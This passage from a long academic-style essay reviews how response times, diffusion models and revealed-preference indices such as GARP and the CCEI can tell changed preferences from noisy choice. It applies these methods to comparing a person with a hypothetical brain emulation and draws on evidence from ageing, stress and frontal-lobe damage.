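Most of the estimates so far depend on an assumption about the noise, such as the bell-like error distribution behind the softmax rule. Without such an assumption, we can learn nothing about preferences from choice rates, a result well known to specialists and the starting point for Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) in *Time Will Tell*. A person who picks A 60% of the time may still have a higher average utility for B, if the noise usually puts A slightly ahead but sometimes puts B far ahead.

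Their example is a choice between a sure $1 and a 5% chance of $20. The person's utility for x dollars is x^α, where α is drawn uniformly between 0.4 and 1.4 for each choice. The person takes the lottery only when α is above 1, which is 40% of the time. But the lottery's advantage in utility can reach 2.31, the sure dollar's is at most 0.83, and on average the lottery has the higher utility by about 0.05. Someone who assumed symmetrical noise would wrongly conclude from the choice frequencies that the sure dollar has the higher average utility.

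Response times help because people answer faster when one option is much better than the other. If option B's utility were sometimes far above option A's, some choices of B would be very quick. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that if, for every time limit, the person chose A at least as often as B among the answers given within the limit, then A's average utility is at least as high as B's. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of the noise, but it does assume that response time depends only on the size of the utility difference, in the same way for both options.

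Suppose a person gives $10 rather than keep $5 on 60 trials out of 100. They give 15 times and keep 8 times within the first second, and give 40 times and keep 22 times within two seconds. Giving also leads at every other time limit, which is evidence that they prefer giving. If they had instead kept the money on 20 of the 26 fastest trials, the test would be inconclusive. It would also be inconclusive for the $20 lottery, because the person's fastest choices would all be for the lottery even though they usually take the sure dollar.

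The test may be less general than it seems, because it recovers the option with the higher average utility, which is not always the one that someone with the average parameter value would choose. In the lottery example the average α is 0.9, and someone whose α was always 0.9 would take the sure dollar. Which option counts as the person's preference depends on a convention for comparing utilities across values of α. The charity task avoids this difficulty because its utility rule is linear in θ. If response times showed that someone preferred giving $10 to keeping $5 and preferred keeping $7 to giving $10, their average θ would lie between 0.5 and 0.7.

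A habit could also make the test misleading. A person who leans towards keeping the money before weighing the offer starts closer to the "keep" boundary, and may keep the money more often at every time limit even if the evidence favours neither option.

Under the stronger assumption that the noise is symmetrical, response times can show whether someone prefers X to Y even if they have only compared each with a third option, Z. Suppose the person chooses Z over X with probability p, which is more than half. The researcher takes all the times at which they chose Z and finds the one below which a share (1 − p)/p of them falls. That share is two thirds when p = 0.6 and a quarter when p = 0.8. Symmetry makes this the time the person takes when Z's advantage is exactly twice its average, so a longer time means a smaller average advantage. If the time is longer for Z against X than for Z against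 Y, Z has a smaller advantage over X than over Y, so the person prefers X to Y. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the researcher can also predict how often the person would choose X over Y.

Standard diffusion models always produce data that satisfy the main condition. So researchers who believe in the diffusion model lose nothing by using the test to find which option a person prefers, and the test doesn't rely on that model being right. But it recovers only the order of preferences, so it could help detect that an emulation now prefers keeping $5, but not that it cares less about money in general.

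### Predicting choices that the model has not seen

Clithero (2018), in *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times*, fitted a logit model to choices alone and a diffusion model to choices and response times. The diffusion model better predicted choices in a different but related setting. *Using Process Data to Improve Choice Predictions* reports a series of consumer experiments in which a diffusion model also predicted better than a logit model for new consumers and new settings. The improvement was greater for new people than for further choices by the same people.

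Better forecasts are evidence that response times contain information about preferences, but they do not prove that k measures evaluation and a measures caution, because a model can predict well even when its parameters are mislabelled. Using response times can also change the estimates. In an experiment on choices between earlier and later rewards, *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* found that using response times mattered for economically relevant parameters. Anyone comparing an original with an emulation should therefore fit both with response times or both without.

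### Slower choice in older people

The largest body of evidence on what slow answers mean comes from research on ageing. Older people take longer over almost every simple task, and psychologists have often attributed this to a general loss of processing speed from noisier neurons. Theisen, Lerche and colleagues (2020), in *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, pooled studies of 1,503 people that compared young adults (mean age 21) with healthy older adults (mean age 70). The tasks had right answers, so drift here measures how fast people gather evidence for the correct one.

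| Parameter | Difference, older minus younger (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Non-decision time | +1.67 |
| Boundary separation (caution) | +0.73 |
| Drift, perceptual tasks | −0.61 |
| Drift, memory tasks | −0.33 |
| Drift, deciding whether letters form a word | +0.62 |

Older people were slower mainly because they took longer to perceive and respond (non-decision time) and wanted more evidence. They gathered evidence more slowly (a lower drift rate) in perceptual and memory tasks but faster when judging words, perhaps because vocabulary keeps growing into late middle age. In *Paper-Based Assessment of the Effects of Aging on Response Time*, one of the pooled studies, the older group's non-decision time was 53 milliseconds longer and its drift rate was higher.

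The averages hide large differences between studies, and only 16 of the 135 drift estimates came from word judgements. Theisen and colleagues also found signs of publication bias for all three parameters. They had searched for studies that reported drift, so the estimates for caution and non-decision time come from an incomplete set. The title of an analysis of about a million people by von Krause, Radev and Voss, *Processing speed is high until age 60*, is consistent with the general picture.

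In the diffusion model, extra caution makes choices more consistent. If a person with k = 1 and s = 1 faces a utility difference of 1, raising their boundary from 1 to 1.25 increases their decision time from 0.76 to 1.06 seconds and their chance of choosing the better option from 88% to 92%. So an emulation that answered more slowly than its original might be more careful and no worse at evaluating. The older Danes in the study by Andersson and colleagues chose more noisily. If they were also more cautious, their drift must have fallen by more than their caution rose, or their noise must have grown. But caution in quick judgements of dots and words may not carry over to choices about money.

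### Timing an emulation

An emulation may run faster or slower than a brain, depending on the computer, so its response times must be measured in simulated time, the time that passes for its neurons. Suppose a perfect copy takes ten seconds to simulate one second, and a researcher fits the model to wall-clock times. The choices will be the same, but the decision times will be ten times as long. With s fixed at 1, the fitted k will fall to about a third and a will roughly triple, because both change by a factor of the square root of ten. The emulation will seem much worse at judging value and much more cautious, but precision will be unchanged because the two changes offset each other.

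If the copying had made every simulated neuron respond at half speed, the emulation's answers would be slow in simulated time too, and the fit would show the same pattern, with k lower and a higher, each by a factor of the square root of two. That would be a real fault in the emulation's speed, but it would not affect its choices.

Non-decision time will almost certainly differ between the original and the emulation. The original read the offer with their eyes and pressed a key with a finger, while the emulation may receive images directly and answer through a simulated hand or none at all. A researcher who compared only average response times could easily miss a fault in the emulation. If the original took 0.40 seconds to perceive and respond and the emulation took 0.24, then an original with k = 1 and an emulation with k = 0.5 would both average 1.16 seconds on the $5 question.

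Varying the offers solves this, because non-decision time adds the same amount to every answer. In the first table, a person with k = 1 and a = 1 takes 0.52 seconds longer at the indifference point than at a utility difference of 2. Halving k alone reduces this gap to 0.24 seconds, and halving a alone reduces it to 0.06 seconds. The emulation's interface must still be as easy to read as the original's. If the emulation sees the amounts less clearly, its drift may fall, as the rats' did, even though its motives and reasoning haven't changed.

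*Deep Latent Variable Modeling of Physiological Signals* (2024) notes that choices and response times can reveal the total non-decision time but not how it divides between perception and movement. It uses the N200, an electrical signal on the scalp, to track when a person starts to gather evidence. In an emulation, researchers could look for the corresponding moment in the simulated neurons. They could compare it with the original person's only if somebody had recorded that person's brain activity during the same task before the scan.

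## What rationality axioms can and cannot show

Nearly all the models so far assume a particular utility function, such as own dollars plus θ times the charity's dollars. A researcher who picks the wrong function may get misleading estimates of both preference and precision. Economists can avoid this choice by testing whether some utility function, whatever its shape, could explain all of a person's decisions. If an original passed the test and its emulation failed, that would suggest impaired cognition. A pass would be weaker evidence that the emulation is faithful, because an emulation can pass with values that the original never held.

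### Revealed preference and GARP

The method works best when people divide a budget. Suppose a person has 10 tokens to spend on dollars for a charity and dollars to keep, and the researcher changes the prices between rounds.

| Round | Price of a dollar to the charity | Price of a dollar to keep | Choice | Cost of the other round's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 tokens | 1 token | Give $4, keep $2 | 8 tokens |
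| 2 | 1 token | 2 tokens | Give $2, keep $4 | 8 tokens |

Both choices cost 10 tokens. In round 1 the person could have given $2 and kept $4 for 8 tokens, then spent the other 2 on more money for either side. They chose to give $4 and keep $2 instead, which reveals that they strictly prefer this division. In round 2 they reveal the opposite preference. No utility function can rank each division above the other, so none can explain both choices.

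The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions of this kind. If a person's choices reveal that they like A at least as much as B, either directly or through a chain of other choices, they must never choose B when A would have cost less. The chain can include many rounds: someone might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. (Researchers have looked for similar cycles in patients with damage to the frontal lobes.)

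The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous utility function, in which more is always better, makes every purchase the best one the person could afford. Contradictory choices clearly cannot come from such a function, but it is surprising that one exists for every finite set of choices without contradictions.

### Measuring how far choices fall short

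A single mistake can violate GARP, so economists usually measure how badly a person violates it. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). The researcher treats the chosen option as preferred to an alternative only if the alternative would have cost no more than some share of the money spent. The CCEI is the largest share at which the contradictions disappear. In the example it is 0.8, because each rejected division cost 8 tokens out of 10.

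A critical cost efficiency index (CCEI) of 1 means that the choices satisfy the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a CCEI of 0.95 means that some utility function ranks each chosen bundle above any bundle more than 5% cheaper. The CCEI is calculated by shrinking every budget by the same proportion until no contradictions remain, so a single severe contradiction can set the score for a whole session.

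Two other measures capture different aspects of inconsistency:

- The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a person's choices that satisfy GARP together. In the example it is one half, because either choice is consistent without the other.
- The money pump index is the share of a person's spending that a trader could extract by exploiting the contradictions. The trader could buy each bundle for 8 tokens at the other round's prices and sell it to the person for 10. That makes a profit of 4 tokens on spending of 20, or 20%.

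Among 1,055 people whom Chen and colleagues tested, people who scored well on one measure mostly scored well on the others.

### Why a score needs a benchmark

Even random choices can score highly. Suppose someone picks a point on each of the two budgets at random. Their choices contradict each other only if they give more than $3.33 in round 1 and keep more than $3.33 in round 2. Each happens a third of the time, so a random chooser satisfies GARP in eight cases out of nine.

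People who choose at random are less likely to satisfy the rationality axioms when they face more rounds. Drichoutis and Nayga (2017), in *Economic rationality under cognitive load*, simulated 50,000 random choosers for each number of budgets.

| Number of budgets | Average CCEI of random choosers | Share scoring at least 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.957 | 66% |
| 20 | 0.891 | 18% |
| 40 | 0.819 | 0.4% |
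| 60 | 0.780 | 0.004% |

Researchers often treat a score of 0.95 on Afriat's efficiency index as the mark of a rational chooser. The economist Hal Varian proposed this threshold for what he called "sentimental reasons". When the test uses ten budgets, two thirds of random choosers reach it.

The benchmark also depends on the prices. *Cortisol meets GARP* (Cettolin, Dalton and colleagues, 2019) reports an average CCEI of 0.64 for simulated random choices from 50 budgets, whereas the corresponding figure from Drichoutis and Nayga is 0.80. This is probably because Cettolin and colleagues allowed more lopsided prices, which make a bad choice waste more of the budget. A score of 0.8 would therefore be typical of random choice in Drichoutis and Nayga's experiment but well above the random average in Cettolin and colleagues' experiment.

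If the researcher repeats the same budget, nobody can violate GARP. Someone who gives everything in one round and keeps everything in the next, at the same prices, has spent the same amount both times, and a utility function that rates the two divisions as equally good explains both choices. GARP therefore cannot detect the variability that Mosteller and Nogee found when they offered people the same bet many times. To compare an emulation with its original, a researcher would need to give both the same set of budgets, with lines that cross often.

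### What a perfect score leaves open

Afriat's theorem gives a test of whether some utility function fits the choices, not whether the original's does. Suppose copying destroyed an emulation's concern for the charity, so that it now keeps every dollar in every round. The utility function "own dollars" explains all its choices, so its CCEI is 1. An emulation that gave everything away would also score 1. If the original had split the money, both emulations' preferences would differ from the original's, but the test would not detect this.

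A perfect GARP score does not show that the emulation is thinking clearly. Suppose it no longer understands the prices and always spends 5 tokens on each side. These choices happen to maximise the product of the two sums, so they satisfy GARP. Chen and colleagues suspect that people use rules like this. In one experiment, 26% of participants chose near the middle whenever the prices in a gambling task were similar. Of these, 45% also chose near the middle when dividing money with a stranger, compared with 20% of the other participants.

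Cettolin and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the standard gambling task, where participants divide money between a red and a blue account and a random draw decides which one pays out. Someone who always puts everything in the blue account satisfies GARP, although they should prefer the red one whenever it is cheaper. Researchers can catch this mistake by adding a mirror image of each choice, with the colours swapped, and computing the score for the enlarged set. This works because the accounts are equally likely to pay out, so the colour should not matter to a careful participant. It would not work for the charity task, because people may have good reasons to treat the charity's money differently from their own.

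Weaker motives and noisier choice would both lower the CCEI by producing more contradictions, so a low score cannot distinguish them any better than the fitted precision can.

When a person's choices pass a test of a rationality axiom, the result always rests on a limited number of choices. Gauthier, Malhotra and Troccoli (2026) point out that the test cannot distinguish people who pass because they are truly consistent from people who pass but are not.

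### Testing the original and the emulation together

The test is more informative about motives if the researcher pools two people's choices. Suppose the original made the choice in round 1 and the emulation made the one in round 2. Any single choice is consistent on its own, but together these two have a CCEI of 0.8, so no single utility function explains both. The original gave $4 when giving was expensive, and the emulation gave only $2 when giving was cheap. That looks like a loss of generosity, and the researcher can detect it without assuming anything about the shape of the utility function.

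Economists have used the same idea to count the kinds of preferences in a population. Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, look for the smallest number of groups needed for one utility function to explain all the purchases within each group. In data on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, no single utility function could explain the choices of more than two thirds of the households.

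Castillo and Freer (2018), in *Revealed differences*, call two people "revealed different" if their combined choices are further from satisfying GARP than either person's choices alone. They used this method to sort 1,182 people from a random sample of the Dutch population into 131 preference types.

An emulation that passes a pooled test with its original may still have different preferences, because the test can find a contradiction only where budget lines cross. With the two budgets above, an emulation that chose at random would contradict its original at most a third of the time. *A Non-Parametric Approach to Heterogeneity Analysis* (2025) replaces the pass-or-fail result with a probability. Its method repeatedly samples people's choices and sorts people into groups that satisfy GARP, then uses the groupings to estimate how likely any two people are to share a utility function.

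Noise causes the opposite error, making identical preferences look different. Suppose the original and the emulation both want to split the money equally, which means $3.33 each in either round, but both make small errors that are equally likely in either direction. The original gives slightly more than $3.33 in round 1 half the time, and the emulation keeps slightly more than $3.33 in round 2 half the time. In the quarter of cases where both happen, no single utility function fits the two choices. If the errors are about 7 cents each, the pooled CCEI is 0.98. Equal sharing is a common aim. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements* (Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues, 2022), 63 of the 148 people asked to divide hypothetical money with their best friend said they had tried to share it fairly.

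The size of the drop in CCEI is therefore more informative than whether there is a drop. Chen and colleagues benchmark this drop when testing whether shoppers' tastes change between seasons. They take the lower of a shopper's CCEIs in two seasons and subtract the CCEI of both seasons combined. They then split the combined purchases at random into two sets of the original sizes and recalculate the drop, repeating this a hundred times. If tastes differ between seasons, the drop should be larger for the actual seasons than for the random splits.

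Pooling spring and winter purchases of meat and vegetables produced an average drop of 0.012, compared with 0.010 for random halves. The difference was statistically significant and fits other evidence in the same data that people buy relatively more vegetables in spring. But most of the drop came from pooling alone, since a larger set of choices has more chances to contain a contradiction. An average difference of 0.002 is detectable with 1,055 shoppers, but would not be with only one original and one emulation.

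Random halves are a fair benchmark only if the two sets of choices are equally noisy. If the emulation has the same preferences as the original but chooses more erratically, shuffling spreads its errors across both halves, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. The original's own variation over time would be a better benchmark. Chen and colleagues applied the same method to the first and second halves of a 22-round session and found that people's preferences seemed to differ between them. If the original had taken the test on two days before the scan, a researcher could check whether the emulation's choices differed from the original's by more than the original's choices differed between those days.

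### Inconsistent choices or the wrong utility function

GARP is more useful for finding out why a fitted model describes someone badly. Suppose an emulation shares equally in both rounds, giving $3.33 and keeping $3.33. Its CCEI is 1, but a researcher who fits the simple rule of maximizing own dollars plus θ times the charity's dollars will get a poor fit, because that rule nearly always favors spending every token on one side. With a softmax rule over the possible divisions, the estimated precision will be zero, as if the emulation chose at random. The researcher could then report a severe cognitive fault, even though the emulation follows a clear principle perfectly.

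In 2018 Yoram Halevy, Dotan Persitz and Lanny Zrill published a way to separate two reasons why a fitted utility function may not match a person's choices. For each choice, the researcher calculates the share of the budget that the person seems to waste, which is how much less they could have spent and still reached the same utility under the chosen function. The researcher then finds the parameters that minimize this waste. Some of the remaining waste may arise because no utility function fits the choices, and the rest arises because the chosen function has the wrong shape.

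If θ = 1, giving $3.33 and keeping $3.33 has a utility of 6.67. The emulation could have reached the same utility for 6.67 tokens by buying only the cheaper kind of dollar, so it seems to waste a third of its budget. No other value of θ lowers the waste in both rounds. The CCEI measures how much waste would remain under the best possible utility function, and here none would.

| Choices in the two rounds | Least waste under the simple rule | Least waste under any utility function | Due to the simple rule |
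|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares both times | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| Give $4 and keep $2, then the reverse | 40% | 20% | 20% |

*Waste is the larger of the two rounds' shares of the budget.*

(Halevy, Persitz and Zrill let the correction differ from one choice to the next, whereas the CCEI applies the same correction to all of them. The principle is the same.)

If an emulation's fitted precision has fallen, this calculation could show whether its choices became less consistent or its preferences took a shape that the model does not allow. A change in shape would be a change in motives, but it would look like noise if we used only the fitted model.

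### Reliability of the scores

Before comparing an emulation's score with its original's, a researcher would need to know how much the score varies when nothing has changed. Nitsch and colleagues studied this in eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants. They used the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. By the convention they adopted, values below 0.5 indicate poor reliability and values between 0.5 and 0.75 indicate moderate reliability.

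In the main experiment, 148 people divided money in two sets of 40 rounds, with three screen layouts: a diagram, a slider and a list of options.

- For the same layout, the reliability of the CCEI was between 0.43 and 0.52.
- Between different layouts, it was about 0.4.
- Over five months, for the 97 people who came back, it was 0.51.
- In five datasets from earlier published studies, it ranged from 0.18 to 0.50.

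The participants who came back could also revise a random selection of their earlier choices. After revision, the average CCEI fell slightly, by 0.025 in one set of choices and 0.013 in the other, and reliability did not improve. This is some evidence against the tremble model, in which people know what they want but occasionally pick the wrong option, because correcting those slips should have made them more consistent. If their preferences fluctuated, a revised choice would be no more likely than the original to fit their other choices. But an earlier study by Breig and Feldman found that revision raised consistency, and Nitsch and colleagues acknowledge that the result may depend on how the screen presents the choices.

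Nitsch and colleagues think that reliability is low mainly because people differ so little. Most participants were highly consistent, and a person's first score predicted their second about half as accurately as guessing the average for everyone. Low reliability for this reason is less worrying for an emulation than for studies that compare people, because what matters for an emulation is how much one person's score varies. But it does vary a fair amount. In the datasets with at least 20 choices per measurement, a person's CCEI typically varied by about 15% between measurements. Nitsch and colleagues consider this small, but for a person with a score of 0.95 it is about 0.14, so if the emulation scored 0.85, the difference might just be ordinary variation.

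A harder task would separate people better, but it can be too hard. In an earlier experiment, Nitsch and Kalenscher (2021, *Influence of memory processes on choice-consistency*) showed students a tilted cube, hid it for up to 30 seconds, and asked which of five other cubes was most like it. They expected the students to choose less consistently after longer delays, but the delay made no difference. The students' scores were no better than random choice at any delay, so the experiment could not show whether memory matters.

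### Consistency in the laboratory and the supermarket

Chen and colleagues tested whether people who choose consistently in one setting also do so in another. They had two years of purchase records from a supermarket chain in southern China and invited regular customers to an experiment. Each of the 1,055 participants made 22 decisions about dividing tokens between two accounts, one of which, picked at random, would pay out. The researchers compared these choices with the same people's monthly purchases of meat and vegetables.

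The average CCEI was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were essentially uncorrelated. The other three indices gave the same result.

The similar averages are also misleading. Chen and colleagues shuffled each person's spending shares between rounds thousands of times and checked whether the actual choices were more consistent than the shuffled ones. In the experiment, 77% of people passed this test, but only 23% did in the supermarket. Real shopping is harder to study because the researchers have to reconstruct each person's budget and prices, and tastes vary with the season and time of day.

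Consistency scores from different tasks in the same kind of setting were somewhat correlated. Another 302 people divided tokens between two risky accounts, between themselves and a stranger, and between ham and tomatoes. The correlation was 0.41 for the risky and social tasks, 0.31 for the risky and food tasks, and 0.25 for the social and food tasks. Some of the correlation may arise because people used the same screen and the same simple rules in each task. Chen and colleagues conclude that consistency may be several skills rather than one.

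So a normal score on a gambling task would be weak evidence that an emulation's choices about a charity are sound. Practice also matters, since people in the first experiment had an average CCEI of 0.967 over the first 11 decisions and 0.981 over the last 11. An emulation that remembered its original's sessions might start with that advantage, which could hide a small loss of ability.

### Stress and mental load

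If GARP scores measure how well someone is thinking, conditions that impair thinking should lower them. Cettolin and colleagues tested this with stress by asking 100 students at Tilburg University to hold a hand in water for up to 90 seconds. The water was painfully cold for 56 of them and pleasantly warm for the rest. Twenty minutes later, the stress hormone cortisol had risen by 47% in the cold-water group. The students then made 50 decisions about dividing money between two accounts. The average CCEI was 0.95 in the cold-water group and 0.94 in the warm-water group.

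A second experiment with 104 students left out the wait, in case the immediate response to pain mattered more than cortisol. The two groups' average CCEI scores were 0.96 and 0.95. Over the first ten decisions, the stressed students were slightly more consistent, averaging 0.99 against 0.98. This is not strong evidence that stress helps, because even random choosers score highly over ten decisions. The first experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.6 standard deviations, which is roughly 0.04 or 0.05 on the CCEI.

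Drichoutis and Nayga found the same for mental load. In the experiment in their 2017 draft, 178 students in Athens made 60 budget decisions while remembering a number, which had eight digits for 87 of them and one digit for the other 91. The longer number impaired performance in a separate task, where students remembering eight digits solved 39% of multiplication problems, compared with 56% for those remembering one. But their average CCEI was 0.94, against 0.93 with one digit, and the other indices showed no significant difference either. The published version, Drichoutis and Nayga (2020), reports two experiments, with no effect on GARP scores or risk preferences in either.

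Other studies found no loss of consistency in people who had drunk alcohol or who took the test at a time of day that did not suit them. In an experiment with simple choices between two options, Dominiak and Duersch (2024) found that mental load changed some choices about risk but did not make people less likely to prefer more money to less.

These results seem to conflict with those of Olschewski and colleagues, who found that load made choices less consistent. Time may explain part of the difference. The Athens students could take as long as they liked over the budgets, and Drichoutis and Nayga suggest that people under load may compensate by deciding more slowly. The two measures also differ in which mistakes they detect. Precision in a softmax model falls when people make more errors in close choices, but the CCEI hardly changes because such errors lose little money. In the example of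 two equal sharers, errors of 7 cents produced a contradiction but lowered the CCEI only to 0.98.

An emulation that chooses somewhat less precisely than its original could have the same critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). A researcher who relied on the CCEI alone would miss this fault, but could find it by fitting a choice model to the emulation's choices between offers near the original's indifference point. The CCEI is better at detecting severe faults, such as an emulation that ignores prices and chooses almost at random.

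## Inconsistent or only variable: evidence from brain damage

Suppose a person decides which of three charities will receive $10. Choosing between two at a time, they pick A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function can explain all three choices. Economists call this pattern a choice cycle and call preferences without cycles transitive.

Two kinds of chooser could produce the same cycle. An intransitive chooser would give the same three answers again tomorrow. They have no ranking of the charities, so a preference parameter fitted to their choices would describe nothing. A variable chooser has a coherent ranking at every moment, but it changes between questions, so tomorrow's answers might contain no cycle.

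Patients with damage to the ventromedial frontal lobe, the lower middle part of the front of the brain, choose in cycles (A over B, B over C, but C over A) more often than healthy people. If an emulation did the same, a researcher would need to know whether its preferences had become inconsistent or its choices had only become more variable.

### Why counting cycles is not enough

Most experiments offer each pair of options once and count the cycles. Someone who tosses a coin for every answer will produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Someone who always picks A over B and B over C, and picks A over C 90% of the time, will produce a cycle only one time in ten.

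The coin-tosser looks less coherent by this count, but could be a variable chooser whose ranking is reshuffled before every question. The more orderly person could not be a variable chooser, because rankings that always put A above B and B above C would also always put A above C, and this person does not always choose A over C.

Researchers still use such counts. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* proposes using the share of intransitive triplets to check the quality of a ranking.

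### Rankings that change from trial to trial

A better test needs many answers to each question, to estimate choice probabilities. One requirement on these probabilities is weak stochastic transitivity: if a person chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least half the time. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) notes that this holds exactly when some utility function gives the higher number to whichever option the person picks more often.

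*Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, a study of roundworms choosing between smells, gives two stricter versions. Moderate transitivity requires the rate for A over C to be at least as high as the lower of the rates for A over B and B over C, and strong transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the higher one. The softmax rule always satisfies the strong version. If it gives 60% for A over B and 60% for B over C, it gives 69% for A over C.

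A variable chooser can break even the weak version. Suppose someone's ranking of the charities changes as follows:

| Ranking, best first | Share of trials | A over B? | B over C? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 45% | yes | yes | yes |
| B, C, A | 15% | no | yes | no |
| C, A, B | 15% | yes | no | no |
| C, B, A | 25% | no | no | no |
| All trials | 100% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

A person whose ranking of the options changes from one answer to the next may usually pick A over B, B over C, and C over A, even though each answer follows a coherent ranking. Similarly, in an election, most voters may prefer A to B, most may prefer B to C, and most may prefer C to A, although no single voter holds all three preferences.

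The mixture model describes choosers of this kind. It assumes that on each trial the person draws one ranking at random from a fixed distribution over all possible rankings, and picks the option that stands higher in it. The psychologist Michel Regenwetter and colleagues developed a statistical test of the model, which rests on the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

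If a person draws a ranking of the options on each trial and picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, each preference is missing from 10% of the rankings. At least 80% of the rankings therefore contain both preferences. Every ranking that contains both also puts A above C, so the person must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. With two rates of 60%, the minimum is only 20%.

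| A over B | B over C | A over C | Left side of the inequality | Mixture model | Weak stochastic transitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.5 | fails | fails |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.75 | passes | fails |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.2 | fails | passes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | passes | passes |

The middle rows show that neither condition implies the other. With up to five options, a mixture of rankings could have produced any set of probabilities that satisfies the inequality for every three options in every order.

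Anyone who follows the softmax rule also passes the mixture model's test, because adding a random error to each utility puts the options in some order on every trial. The model therefore cannot distinguish a person whose preferences fluctuate from one who misjudges options that they value steadily. It can only distinguish both from choices that no ranking could produce.

### More cycles after frontal damage

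The ventromedial frontal lobe became a focus of research on choice because activity there rises with the value a person places on an option. In 2007 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah reported that patients with damage to this area made more cyclical choices between foods, between colours and between famous people than patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes.

In *Ventromedial Frontal Lobe Damage Disrupts Value Maximization in Humans*, Camille, Griffiths and colleagues (2011) tested GARP with real choices between bundles of two snack foods. Participants with ventromedial damage were more likely to violate GARP.

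Henri-Bhargava, Simioni and Fellows (*Ventromedial frontal lobe damage disrupts the accuracy, but not the speed*, 2012) compared 15 patients with ventromedial damage, 8 with other frontal damage and 23 healthy people. In each of five categories (fruits, vegetables, colours, landscapes and puppies), participants chose once from each of the 66 pairs of 12 items. The researchers ranked the items by how often each participant chose them, then counted choices of a lower-ranked item over a higher-ranked one as errors. Any such choice is part of a cycle. Patients with ventromedial damage made more of these errors than either other group.

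The patients did about as well as the others at judging which man was older, which line was longer and which patch was closest to pure blue, so a general fault in judging or answering is a less likely explanation. Their response times were also normal, and they too took longer over items close together in their ranking. Henri-Bhargava and colleagues argue that the times would have been different if all the items had seemed equally good or if the patients had answered impulsively. They suggest instead that the patients' values were unstable from trial to trial.

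That explanation describes someone whose choices vary, but the researchers could not test it because they offered each pair only once. The studies are also less independent than they seem, because seven of the 15 patients had taken part in the GARP experiment and three in the 2007 study. The result held without those three.

### Asking fifteen times

Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, tested whether preferences after ventromedial damage are intransitive or only variable, which earlier work had not tested. They compared 13 patients with ventromedial damage, 10 patients with frontal damage elsewhere (frontal controls) and 20 healthy people of similar age and education. Most of the patients had lived with their injuries for years.

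Participants chose between artworks, between brands of chocolate bar, and between gambles with equal average payoffs. In each category, five items made ten pairs, and each pair came up 15 times, usually spread over two days. Another 10 or 11 items made pairs that came up only once, so that the researchers could also count cycles using the older method. They picked artworks and brands that people tend to like about equally, because choices between something a person loves and something they hate vary little.

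None of the 39 tests on patients with ventromedial damage (13 people, three categories) rejected the mixture model. In 34 of them the observed percentages satisfied every triangle inequality outright, and in the other five the violations were small enough to be due to chance. The model failed in one of the 30 tests on frontal controls and five of the 60 on healthy people. (The paper's overall count of 124 passes out of 129 is one too high.)

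The patients were still more erratic:

| Group | Cyclical choices | Noise in the diffusion model |
|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial damage (13) | 9.93% | 0.12 |
| Other frontal damage (10) | 9.09% | 0.07 |
| Healthy (20) | 5.71% | 0.09 |

The noise estimates come from a drift-diffusion model fitted to the repeated choices and their timing. Patients with ventromedial damage had more noise than healthy people (p = 0.047) and than frontal controls (p < 0.001), and no other parameter differed significantly between groups. If drift and caution stay the same, raising the noise from 0.09 to 0.12 lowers the softmax precision by about 44%. Someone who gave to a charity 88% of the time would then give about 75% of the time, close to the emulation's 73% in the opening example.

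But Yu and colleagues had to fix one parameter to set the scale, and they fixed the boundary at the same value for everyone. The data would look the same if the patients had ordinary noise, a lower boundary and a proportionally weaker drift, which would make them less careful and worse at telling the options apart.

### The frontal controls

The results for the frontal controls do not fit easily with the account in which ventromedial damage produces cycles by making preferences variable. The frontal controls made almost as many cyclical choices as the patients with ventromedial damage, and significantly more than healthy people. Yet their estimated noise was the lowest of the three groups, though not significantly below that of healthy people. The correlation between noise and cyclical choices was 0.67 among patients with ventromedial damage, but only 0.13 across all participants.

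Yu and colleagues suggest that the frontal controls made more cyclical choices than in earlier studies because the experiment included gambles, and the areas damaged in these patients contribute to decisions about risk. This explanation would be stronger if the extra cyclical choices had been concentrated in the gambles, but the analysis showed no sign that differences between groups depended on the category. Yu and colleagues also point out that no single frontal control made significantly more cyclical choices than healthy people, whereas three patients with ventromedial damage did, even after correction for multiple tests.

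Repetition may also have helped. The noise estimates come from pairs the participants saw 15 times, and the cycles from pairs they saw once. A frontal control who remembered earlier answers, or settled on a view of five familiar artworks, could have answered steadily on the repeated pairs and erratically on the new ones. The researchers spaced out the repetitions to limit the use of memory but could not rule it out.

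Damage to this area doesn't always make choices noisier either. Manohar, Lockwood and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making*, studied 16 people with damage to the middle of the frontal lobe on one side and one man, MJ, with ventromedial damage on both sides. Participants learned which of two colours was more likely to win, then bet on their choice. Neither MJ nor the other patients differed from 33 healthy people in learning rate or decision noise. MJ won £114, more than anyone else, because he placed his large bets on the right trials. Perhaps the damage disturbs values people have to work out for themselves, such as how much they like a painting, more than values they have just learned from wins and losses.

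### What passing the test supports

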